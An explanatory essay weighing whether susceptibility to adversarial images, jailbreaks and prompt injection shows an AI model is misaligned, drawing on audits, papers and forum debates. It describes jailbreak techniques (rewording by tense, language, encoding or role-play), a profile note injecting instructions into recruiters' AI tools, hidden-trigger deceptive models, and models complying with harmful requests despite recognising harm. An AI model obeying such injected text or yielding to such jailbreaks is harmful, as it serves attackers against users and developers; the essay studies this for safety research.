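# Does vulnerability to adversarial attack show that an AI model is undesirable?

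## What are adversarial attacks, and what could make a model undesirable?

An adversarial attack on an AI model is an input designed to make the model give an output its developers did not intend. Researchers have studied these attacks for more than a decade, first on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, and later on language models. Some attacks only embarrass a developer, while others could help someone commit a crime. In either case, people often conclude that the model as a whole is unsafe or badly made, or that its values differ from the ones its developer meant to give it. Whether any of these conclusions follows depends on the kind of attack and on what "undesirable" means.

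### Kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it while people see no relevant change. For instance, an attacker could start with a photograph of a golden retriever that a classifier labels correctly, then lighten some pixels and darken others by amounts too small to notice. The classifier then labels the photograph "container ship". The changes look like faint noise, but the attacker has computed them to cause the misclassification.

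A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, studied a harmless version of this problem. They trained three small language models never to write the word "purple". When asked what color red and blue make, one model answered with a color "intermediate between the two". With the better of two training methods, all three models avoided the word on every ordinary test question. The researchers then ran an automated search for strings of text to add to the questions. With these additions, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

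In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, to divert it from its user's task. In 2026 a software developer tired of recruiters' automated messages put a note in his LinkedIn profile telling any AI that read it to write in Old English and address him as "My Lord". He then received a recruiter's message that opened "My Lord Arthur" and continued in something like the English of the year 900 (Tom's Hardware, *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio to force recruitment spam*). Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak mainly in who the attacker is. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user. It calls the LinkedIn kind "indirect" prompt injection because the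 instructions arrive through an outside resource that the attacker controls.

### The mathematics of an image attack

For images, the attacker's problem has a standard form:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \,\le\, \epsilon} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, written as a list of its pixels' color values, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker adds the perturbation $\delta$, a list of the same length, to the image. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers set by training, which the attacker does not change. The loss, $L$, is a measure of error that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The size of the perturbation is $\|\delta\|_p$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The attacker searches the permitted perturbations for the one that makes the loss as large as possible.

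Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the problem for any set of permitted changes. The usual choice is a limit on size, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains, and the subscript $p$ determines how to measure it. With $p = \infty$, the size of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single color value. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used this measure with an $\epsilon$ of 4/255, so no value could move by more than four steps on the common scale from 0 to 255. Attacks still lowered the accuracy of two classifiers in their study that developers had already hardened. A ResNet-101 labeled 71.0% of ordinary images correctly and 42.2% under a standard set of attacks, while a Swin-L fell from 79.7% to 62.3%.

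The hardening method is adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues write it by wrapping a second problem around the attacker's:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \,\le\, \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average over images and labels drawn from the data, $\mathcal{D}$. At each step the training program searches for a damaging perturbation of a training image, then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the damaged version. If the loss stayed near zero for every permitted perturbation, no permitted attack could make the network misclassify an image. In practice the loss does not get that low. The best network Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, though their best network for handwritten digits kept more than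 89%.

Even a perfect score would cover only the permitted set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* points out that many realistic variations in images fall outside any such limit on size. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with text. They trained their "purple" models further on ten of the attack strings, and the models then resisted new strings that the search had built against the earlier versions. But when they ran the search again on the newly trained models, the models avoided the word less than 9% of the time, down from 100%.

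### What a test has to specify

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its intended behavior under a given class of attacks. A threat model defines that class by specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge, allowed changes and resources. In the formula for images, the attacker wants a wrong label and may change each color value by at most $\epsilon$. The threat model must also state whether the attacker knows $\theta$ ("white-box" access) or can only submit inputs and look at outputs ("black-box" access).

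Text has no comparable limit, since a jailbreaker may write anything. Testers therefore have to put the rules into words, and their rules differ considerably. Kim and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), an audit by the research organization FAR.AI, used fixed attacks assembled mostly from publicly known techniques and excluded any method that adapts to the target's replies. A model could therefore pass this kind of audit and still fail the kind of test Kim and colleagues ran.

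Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that a judge (a person or program) counts as achieved within a stated number of attempts. The rate depends on the number of attempts and how strict the judge is, so two published rates may not be comparable. Testers also use the rate to define a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests to the same system. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if its success rate is above 75% in at least one of five areas of misuse.

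It also matters whether the tester attacked the model, which is the trained network, or the system, which includes the filters, monitors and access rules around it. In the "purple" experiment, a trivial program that discards any answer containing the word defeats the attack, but the model itself remains just as vulnerable. This filter works because the forbidden output is easy to define, and nobody has an equally exact test for "harmful". For AI agents, which take actions as well as answer, *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that protection has to be outside the network, because whether an action is safe depends on what authority the user has granted, and the model's inputs do not contain that information.

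A member of the public who attacks a commercial chatbot by typing prompts into it is attacking the whole system, which may include filters as well as the model. If the chatbot refuses, the person usually cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

### Four meanings of "undesirable"

People who call a model undesirable after an attack may have any of four complaints in mind, and a developer could fix one without fixing the others. The model may be open to misuse, so people who want harmful help can get it. It may be misaligned, meaning disposed to pursue aims or act on values that its makers or users would reject. It may perceive differently from people, with internal activity or classifications that poorly match those of people or other primates. Or its developer may have been careless, leaving out precautions it could reasonably have taken.

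Vulnerability to jailbreaks is itself a form of openness to misuse, but it is at most a sign of misalignment, unhumanlike perception or carelessness. In the FAR.AI audit of July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on leading models, with requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, at an estimated cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. When experts guided the combinations, the counts rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

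If a model is considered undesirable because it is open to misuse, a successful attack demonstrates the problem almost directly. Someone with modest funds and similar tools can get help that the safeguards are meant to withhold, which is unacceptable whatever the model's character.

The same figures are much weaker evidence of misalignment. Grok 4.5 may have no settled disposition against helping with weapons, or it may have one that fails on strangely worded input, as the "purple" models failed at a rule with no moral content. Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the earlier Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly as its predecessor or worse in the other four areas. That looks more like a repair in one place than a change in the model's values, which favors a mundane reading. The strength of the figures as evidence of misalignment depends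 on how much more often misaligned models break than well-aligned ones do, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

A text jailbreak is almost irrelevant to whether a model perceives things as people do. An adversarial image is more relevant, since the model and people disagree about it. But the complaint is about how the model sorts images in general, and an image built to cause disagreement is a poor sample of those. Resistance to attack doesn't establish likeness to people either. Reznik and colleagues took four classifiers hardened against attack, generated pictures on which pairs of them disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the pictures built to set a given classifier against another, its labels matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance. Since the researchers built these pictures to cause disagreement too, the figure doesn't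 measure everyday agreement.

The case for carelessness is fairly strong, mostly because Timm and colleagues report that publicly described defenses, which other developers already use in their products, could have prevented the failures. The number of jailbreaks alone would be weaker evidence, because an attack that no known defense stops can succeed against a careful developer's model too. Some apparent failures are also choices. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, warn that tests can penalize a model for behavior its developer decided not to restrict, such as answering questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. It is hard to see help with mass-casualty weapons as such a choice.

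### What researchers mean by "alignment"

Misalignment is the most serious of these complaints and the hardest to define, because researchers use "alignment" to mean different things. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, notes that not all the definitions are compatible. A common one covers an AI's goals, values and behavior. Scientists know little about what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so much research uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

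Under that definition, any jailbroken model counts as misaligned, because it has done something its developer did not intend. People can use the word this way, but then calling a jailbroken model misaligned adds no information.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals of alignment. Under "task reliability", an aligned AI does what people want it to do. Under "social judiciousness", its outputs should not create or worsen undesirable trends in society, in the settings where people use it. Under "takeover avoidance", it should not optimize for undesirable effects in the world. A model that writes "purple" after that training fails at task reliability, but nobody would conclude that it is seeking power. Jha and colleagues also argue that progress on one ideal can set back another. Training a model to make fewer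 things up may reduce the spread of misinformation, but researchers who fear a takeover may object that it also makes a scheming system more competent. The paper advises researchers to state what they are aligning and to what.

Vision studies use the word "alignment" in yet another way. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examines whether "more aligned" image models are harder to attack. It measures alignment on 106 benchmarks from a library called BrainScore, including tests of how closely a model matches brain activity and behavior. "Human-likeness" is a clearer name for this property. The paper's findings about image models cannot settle whether an easily jailbroken chatbot has bad values.

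Defining robustness is also a problem. Beyer and colleagues use the word to mean a language model's ability to stay aligned and safe despite adversarial inputs, so this meaning includes alignment. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) objects to combining the two, because any ambiguity in measuring alignment then carries over to measuring robustness. Beyer and colleagues do usefully distinguish whether a model holds to its developer's goals from whether those goals are good, since a model could hold firmly to bad ones.

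An attack can therefore be informative evidence of misalignment only if "misalignment" means a disposition that would also show itself outside the attack. The list of complaints above uses the word in this sense, to mean aims or values that makers or users would reject.

### From "easier to attack" to "worse"

Most arguments of this kind compare models, and these comparisons can be confounded. A confounder is a factor that influences two things and so can link them even if neither causes the other. For example, children with bigger feet in a primary school read better because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Among children of the same age, the link should all but disappear.

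Money could confound a comparison between AI developers. A rich company can pay both for filters that stop attacks and for long, careful work on its model's behavior, so the two would be correlated across the industry even if neither affected the other. Among the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues chose, the ResNet-101 was the easiest to attack. It was also the smallest, with 44.5 million parameters against the Swin-L's 196.5 million, and its training was shorter. If it were also worse at something else, its size or training might explain both weaknesses.

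A successful jailbreak shows directly that a model can be misused. The disputed question is whether, among otherwise similar models, the one that is easier to attack is also more likely to have bad values, to perceive the world less as people do, or to have been built carelessly.

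## Why do some people take jailbreaks as a sign of misalignment?

People who take jailbreaks as a sign of misalignment usually begin by arguing that the broken rule should have been easy to learn. A language model learns from a vast amount of text in which people condemn poisoning and murder, and its developer then trains it to refuse to help with either. If the model still explains how to make a nerve agent when someone rewords the question, the training may have changed its usual answers without giving it the value behind them.

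### A simple rule that models fail to follow

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* makes the argument in almost this form. It was posted in the winter of 2025–26 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, apparently by Jeremy Andreoletti, who defended it in the comments.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who helped introduce the term "inner alignment", explained the idea on the podcast AXRP (2021). Training reduces a loss function, which may fail to capture what people want. This is a problem of outer alignment. Even with a good loss function, the model may learn to follow a different objective, which is a problem of inner alignment. For example, an owner might rightly scold a dog every time it takes food from the table, but the dog may learn to leave the food alone only while the owner is in the room.

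"Alignment by default" is the view that capable models will learn human values without much special effort, because the training data are full of them. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next*, another forum post, defends this view partly by citing Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which it describes as so strongly aligned that the model resists attempts to make it harmful.

The case against alignment by default has five premises:

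1. The rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm is simple. The author leaves out borderline requests and considers only clear ones, such as a request for a nerve-agent recipe or for help hacking a hospital.
2. The rule is common in the training data. The internet also contains gratuitous cruelty, but the worst of it is a tiny fraction.
3. Developers have trained the rule heavily and correctly. Nobody labeled a nerve-agent recipe a good answer, so the fault isn't in the training signal. AI companies also have strong commercial and regulatory reasons to get this right.
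4. The model knows that the request is harmful, apparently even while it is complying.
5. Models comply anyway when someone changes the request's language, tense, encoding or file format. Developers fix one weakness and others appear, often within days of a new model's release.

The author concludes that the models probably understood the rule but learned "narrow proxies" for it, which produce correct refusals on prompts like those used in training but fail on others. The post calls this a textbook case of inner misalignment.

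This is a fairly good argument against alignment by default. If models absorb human values easily, a simple and heavily trained prohibition should be among the first they absorb. The author adds that if developers eventually stopped all jailbreaks, that would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, since it would have taken them years of trial and error.

The argument for inner misalignment is weaker, because a jailbreak demonstrates it only in the loose sense that the rule a model learned is narrower than the one its developer intended. Hubinger's main concern is a model that searches for ways to achieve some objective of its own. A model that refuses a request in English but complies in another language needn't have any such objective. Its refusals may cover too few cases, like those of the models trained never to write "purple".

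The post anticipates this reply and argues that a mere failure of robustness doesn't explain why a model would break a rule it seems to know. The fourth premise therefore matters most. It is also the hardest to check, because a model that can label a request as harmful when asked may not use that ability while answering.

People disagree partly because they use the word "misalignment" differently. In the comments on *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"*, one reader suggested that a model that gives a user bomb instructions is aligned with the user but misaligned with the company that trained it to refuse. Another replied that the model isn't acting as an agent. In that reader's view, someone is using the model against its creator's wishes, as people do when they make fake pornography with image generators, which nobody calls misalignment.

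### Shallow training and conflicting norms

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, makes a philosophical version of the argument. He defines alignment by a model's outputs, so he doesn't have to decide what a model wants or whether it can have moral values. Developers have largely settled on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the norms for those outputs. To train a model to follow them, developers usually have people compare its answers, train a second network to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the model to give answers that the second network scores highly.

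Millière argues that the dispositions this training produces are shallow in two ways. First, the training leaves dangerous abilities in place and only makes them harder to reach. He cites evidence that it mainly changes the first few words of an answer, and that a little more training on malicious or even innocent examples can bring the harmful behavior back. Second, it ties responses to particular kinds of prompt. A model that has learned to refuse questions about building a bomb will usually also refuse questions about building a missile, but it may not refuse in a setting unlike anything in its training.

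Attackers set a model's norm of being helpful against its norm of avoiding harm by describing a situation in which refusing seems unhelpful. They don't have to convince the model that harm is good. The answer then depends on whether the wording more strongly activates the model's disposition to help or its disposition to refuse. In Millière's account, an ordinary language model has no further process for working out which norm should take priority.

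People do have such a process, though they don't always use it. Someone who could prevent an accident by breaking a promise can work out that preventing harm matters more in this case. Psychologists often contrast fast, intuitive responses with slower reflection that can override them. For example, if a caller claims to be a colleague and urgently asks for access to a secure system, an employee's first impulse may be to help. A careful employee can still stop to consider what would happen if the story were false, or whether there is a safer way to help.

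Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem to test this account directly. Millière tried several attacks on R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sometimes its reasoning included a safety concern, but its answer supplied the harmful material anyway. In another case R1 refused in its answer, but its reasoning, which users could read, already contained the withheld material. He also reports that OpenAI's o1 did better than the company's standard model, GPT-4o, on a jailbreak benchmark, though it still failed against 28% of attacks that used the most effective techniques. On a public platform for attacking models, people succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o.

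He concludes that written reasoning is not yet genuine deliberation, which would require a model to notice conflicts between norms even in new situations, judge how much each norm matters there, settle the conflict on principle, and then act on the result. R1 clearly failed at the last step.

These results are now old. Millière's claim was that a determined attacker can get harmful output from any current model relatively easily. That is harder to defend for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models for which the FAR.AI audit found no universal jailbreak. His diagnosis may still be right, because the audit can't show whether newer models weigh norms any better than R1 did. It used fixed attacks, so a more flexible attacker might have succeeded, and outside filters may have stopped attacks that would have worked on the models alone.

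Better evidence for the diagnosis comes from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. Millière reports that o1, trained this way, let through fewer harmful requests and refused fewer legitimate ones. Training that only made the model more cautious should have increased wrongful refusals, so the fall in both errors suggests that the model got better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. It remained vulnerable to attack, however.

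Millière's point about conflicting norms explains jailbreaks that give the model a reason to comply, but not why translating a request can work, since the conflict between helping the user and preventing harm is the same in both languages. His point about narrow training does explain that failure. He accepts that some attacks don't depend on conflicting norms, and says that a separate program can easily detect the ones made of meaningless text.

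If he is right, a jailbreak shows that a model lacks an ability that people have. This is a serious defect in a system that strangers can use, but it doesn't mean the model has aims its makers would reject.

### When one failure is enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a different argument in 2018. He argued that good average performance isn't enough for powerful AI systems, because a catastrophic failure could quickly do irreversible damage. Developers therefore need to know that a system will never fail too badly, even on rare or unfamiliar inputs. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger is especially worried about a model that performs well throughout training but behaves unacceptably on some input after release. Following Christiano, he counts honest mistakes and failures to do anything interesting as acceptable.

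Hubinger uses a simple model to show how little a clean record proves. Suppose a system has behaved acceptably in all $n$ steps of training, and its developer will then use it for $m$ steps. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that it behaves acceptably at any one step. If every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of at least one unacceptable step in use is

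$$1-\int_0^1 (n+1)\,p^{n}\,p^{m}\,dp \;=\; \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

The factor $(n+1)p^n$ describes what the developer should believe about $p$ after $n$ good steps, and $p^m$ is the chance that the next $m$ steps are all good. After a million good steps in training, the risk of at least one bad step is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and about 50% over the next million. The risk is low only if $m$ is much smaller than $n$, a condition Hubinger calls hard to satisfy.

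Even this calculation assumes that the inputs a model receives in use resemble those in training. A jailbreaker breaks that assumption by looking for inputs that the developer missed. A deceptive model could also break it by waiting for a signal that testers can't produce. Hubinger uses Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a certain very large number. Nobody had found those factors when Hubinger wrote, so testers couldn't trigger the behavior without factoring the number themselves, but someone might publish the factors after the model's release.

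On this argument, jailbreaks show that some inputs can still make a model behave dangerously after training. If years of effort haven't stopped some prompts from getting a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, developers have little reason to trust the same methods to remove a hidden trigger for worse behavior.

This still doesn't make the jailbroken model misaligned. Christiano himself distinguishes benign failures, in which a system handles an unfamiliar situation badly and may behave erratically or serve an outside attacker, from malign ones, in which it stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. Most jailbreaks look benign in this sense because the attacker supplies the goal. Christiano compares benign failures to security vulnerabilities and doubts that developers need to eliminate all of them, or could.

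Others think the distinction between being vulnerable and having bad values offers limited comfort. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment*, a short list of reasons for concern, includes the possibility that an advanced system's good values won't matter if it is powerful enough and can be made to misbehave badly. This possibility is a reason to fear vulnerable systems, but it provides no evidence about their values.

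### The deceived agent

In the first objection in the LessWrong thread, a commenter argued that an AI tricked into causing a disaster might still have absorbed a moral system. The commenter compared it to the boy in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, who destroys an alien planet while believing he is playing a simulation. He does something terrible, but he has been deceived, and his values may be perfectly good.

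According to this objection, the model didn't know what it was doing. Another commenter replied that the boy held a false belief, whereas a jailbroken model generally doesn't. We would call someone unethical if they were talked into murder without any threat or reward and knew throughout that it was very wrong.

A third participant answered that many jailbreaks do depend on false beliefs. The attacker invents unusual circumstances in which answering would be right, and the model can't check the story. The commenter called the assistant in that case "a sucker" that still has its values. When such a story works, it even suggests that the model has absorbed some morality, because a moral excuse wouldn't affect a system without any.

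This objection is persuasive when the request is mild and the story would justify granting it. It is less persuasive for the requests the post is about, because hardly any story would justify giving a stranger a recipe for a nerve agent. A model that accepts such a story has made a moral mistake as well as a factual one. The objection also doesn't explain jailbreaks that contain no lie. A request in a different language or file format needn't misrepresent anything, and a string of gibberish makes no claims. The commenters disagreed about how common deceptive jailbreaks are. One pointed out that counting them in collections of real jailbreaks could settle the matter, but nobody in the thread had done so.

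### Comparison with people

The post assumes that anyone who understood the rule would also apply it to a request that had been translated or placed inside a data file. But people with good values get fooled too. Fraudsters exploit respect for authority and the wish to return a favor, and they do better when their targets are tired or busy. If being fooled doesn't show that an employee has bad values, it's not clear why it would show that a model does.

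Millière considers a version of this objection to his claim that deliberation protects people. He replies that people usually fall for such tricks when they fail to deliberate, and that training helps. He describes senior officials who handle national security secrets as remarkably hard to manipulate. He also thinks human performance is the wrong target. We want self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers, and we should want AI systems to be harder to manipulate than people, especially if those systems can do more harm.

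Those are good reasons to demand more robust models, but they don't fully answer the question about values. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to models. An employee who received a thousand versions of the same suspicious request would soon notice the pattern, but a chatbot that doesn't remember earlier conversations may treat each request as the first, so an attacker can keep trying until one works. Some of the difference in resistance may come from memory rather than moral judgment.

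The objection is strongest for attacks that also fool people, such as emotional appeals, false authority and invented emergencies. It barely applies to attacks that change a request's tense, encoding or file format. An employee who refuses to reveal a password won't reveal it just because the caller asks again in the past tense. The post is right that models differ from people in these cases, though the difference may lie in how they process text.

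### The character that complied

Some critics deny that a language model has a single set of values for a jailbreak to reveal. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a model can simulate many characters, and that only a character can be aligned or misaligned. On this view, asking whether the whole model is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed. The helpful assistant a developer trained may be well aligned, but some jailbreaks get the model to play a different character. According to the commenter, these include direct role-play, as well as long conversations and many fake examples that gradually move the model away from its usual character.

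In February 2026, Anthropic presented a related idea on its *Alignment Science Blog*, the "persona selection model", in which Claude is something like a character in a story that an AI generates. If this is roughly right, and a jailbreak brings out a different character, that character's harmful answers are poor evidence about the one most users meet.

Andreoletti accepted much of this but replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. He takes alignment by default to imply that developers can easily train an aligned character, and that they can easily make it dominant enough to stay in control under realistic attack. He considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the second claim and weak evidence against the first. The commenter agreed about the second claim and cited research on keeping models in their default character as a sign of progress.

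This exchange distinguishes a bad assistant from a good one that is easily displaced. A user who doesn't attempt jailbreaks has less to fear from the good but easily displaced assistant, although the same commenter noted that long emotional conversations with a vulnerable person can also displace the usual character. A company worried about criminals has reason to fear both. The objection doesn't apply to jailbreaks in which the assistant stays in character, such as those that use a plausible excuse or make a plain request in another language. Andreoletti cites such jailbreaks as evidence that the assistant itself isn't robustly aligned.

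### Values that hold in some situations

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the idea that a value must survive every possible input. In his view, values influence decisions when particular situations activate them. Someone who values candy may seek it when hungry and ignore it at other times. Many of the habits that make up this value could change or disappear, and the person would still value candy. In the same way, a model might have a value against causing harm that fails to become active in some strange contexts, so a failure there wouldn't show that the model never acquired the value.

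Turner also argues that an agent with a value has reason to avoid situations that would make it act against that value. He imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this while he is elsewhere, he can stay away from the house and try to change. Because such an agent cares about what it values, it has no wish to fool itself. Turner contrasts it with an agent that cares only about getting a high score from an evaluator. The second agent has an incentive to look for inputs that fool the evaluator, so the evaluator would have to be extremely robust.

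But Turner's reassurance depends on the agent having some choice of situation, and a public chatbot has very little. Strangers choose its inputs, and some of them are looking for the equivalent of the vacation home. Turner grants that someone could feed an agent an input that defeats its values. He also agreed with a reader that small changes in the strength of these influences could sometimes alter behavior abruptly, and called this a key source of danger.

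A second difficulty arises when one AI system checks another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, argues that vulnerability causes serious problems for existing alignment proposals, many of which rely on helper models to train or supervise a main one. If the main system learns to exploit its supervisor's mistakes, it acts something like a jailbreaker that keeps searching for weaknesses, and good values wouldn't be enough to protect the supervisor.

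*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests a more practical standard, that an AI's motivations need to produce safe behavior on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, meaning those that give it an opportunity to go rogue. Under this standard, many failures that researchers could produce only by searching with full access to a model's parameters don't count against the model. The standard is stricter about easy attacks that people already use, at least for a system that could do serious damage on its own.

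Turner's view also makes the breadth of a value important, because a value that influences decisions in more situations plays a larger part in an agent's life. A model that refuses harmful requests in nearly every form, and fails only on a string that took a computer days to find, could still have a broad value against harm. If a model's refusals disappear when the user changes the tense of a request, its value against harm is probably much narrower.

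## If every model can be broken, what does one successful attack show?

How much a jailbreak should change anyone's opinion of a model depends on how often the same attack would succeed against a well-aligned model. If it would nearly always succeed, the jailbreak is almost no evidence of misalignment, however alarming the output.

### Updating on a jailbreak

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

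$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\text{not } M \mid E)} \;=\; \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \text{not } M)}$$

Here $M$ is the hypothesis that the model is misaligned and $E$ is the new evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an investigator thinks, before any testing, that a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, which is odds of 1 to 4. Testers with plenty of time can break 99% of misaligned models and 95% of aligned ones, and they break this one. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so the successful attack raises the probability of misalignment only from 20% to about 20.7%.

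Now suppose the testers report that they broke the model within ten minutes, which happens with 60% of misaligned models and 30% of aligned ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds of misalignment double to 1 to 2, and the probability rises to 33%.

With the first set of numbers, a failure to break the model would have been much more informative than a success. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.01/0.05, and the probability of misalignment would fall below 5%. In practice, a filter outside the model might have stopped the attacks, which would bring the ratio back toward 1.

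Patient experts can probably break any model, since the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks even in well-defended systems. We therefore learn little from a report that someone broke a model, but we can learn more from how much the break cost. The FAR.AI audit found universal jailbreaks for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini's cost nearly five times as much.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measures resistance on a continuous scale. The attack repeatedly adds random noise to a harmful prompt until the model gives a harmful answer. Each prompt has a "barrier", the negative logarithm of the average chance that one attempt succeeds. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, the average barrier was 0.72 before the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant and 4.40 afterward, which correspond to chances of roughly 1 in 2 and 1 in 80 per attempt. By Biroli's formula,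 ten thousand attempts would break either version on nearly every prompt, so a yes-or-no test with that many attempts would hardly distinguish them.

These figures show why the time to the first break can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had similar average barriers, 2.75 and 3.03, but Llama's varied far more from prompt to prompt. Llama broke almost at once on some requests and only after a long time on others, so an attacker who stopped at the first success would underestimate its average resistance. The figures don't rank models by safety, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the noise for each one.

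### A theorem about language models

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect nearly all models to fail. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behavior, such as politeness. They then treat a language model, $\mathbb{P}$, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

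$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The components are probability distributions over text, not separate parts of the network, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved one before anyone enters a prompt. The theorem assumes that $\alpha$ is above zero, though it may be tiny. It also assumes that the ill-behaved component's average score is at most $\gamma$, a negative number, after every prompt. Finally, the components must remain distinguishable, meaning that when the text comes from $\mathbb{P}_-$, each further sentence must raise the log-likelihood ratio of $\mathbb{P}_-$ to $\mathbb{P}_+$ by more than $\beta$ on average.

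Under these assumptions, for any $\epsilon$ above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. The prompt needs no more than this number of sentences:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof uses Bayes' rule again, with the prompt as evidence about which component is producing the text. Each ill-behaved sentence multiplies the odds in favor of $\mathbb{P}_-$ by roughly $e^{\beta}$, so even a tiny starting weight soon grows large. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With the values least favorable to the attacker, 30 and 5, and with $\epsilon$ at 0.1, seven sentences are enough, even though the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of about one in ten trillion.

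Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used sentences it wrote to prompt the ordinary chat version. About three sentences were enough to misalign the chat version. These tests covered traits such as agreeableness, so the estimates may not apply to behaviors such as helping with weapons.

This theorem guarantees only that a prompt can make the model behave about as badly as its ill-behaved component does on average, because the prompts in the proof work by making that component dominate the model's output. Suppose the component writes insults (scored −1) 60% of the time and polite sentences (scored +1) 40% of the time, for an average of −0.2. The theorem then guarantees a prompt that brings the whole model's average to about −0.2, but not one that makes it insult people every time. One commenter in the LessWrong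 thread on jailbreaks cited the theorem as proof that a suitable prompt can make any behavior with a nonzero probability almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper.

The existence of a dangerous prompt also doesn't mean that attackers can find it. As another commenter pointed out, cryptographic systems can be defeated by an input too, the correct password, and their designers only have to make it too hard to find.

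The theorem is little help in comparing models. It applies equally whether a model's ill-behaved component has a weight of 1% or one in ten trillion, so we can't distinguish these models by whether they can be broken. The length of the prompt helps only slightly more. If a developer makes the weight $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the guaranteed length grows by less than a sentence and a half when $\beta$ is 5, and by about a third of a sentence when $\beta$ is 20.

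Safety training may even shorten the prompt an attack needs. Wolf and colleagues found that $\beta$ was about five times larger in a safety-trained model than in one without such training. They conjecture that the training makes bad behavior rarer but also more distinct from good behavior, and so easier to trigger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training raises $\log(1/\alpha)$ from 10 to 30 and $\beta$ from 4 to 20. The ill-behaved component's weight falls by a factor of nearly 500 million, yet the prompt length guaranteed to work drops from 3.4 sentences to 1.7. These lengths are upper limits, and shorter prompts may work in both cases, but a model could plausibly become better behaved in ordinary use and easier to attack at the same time.

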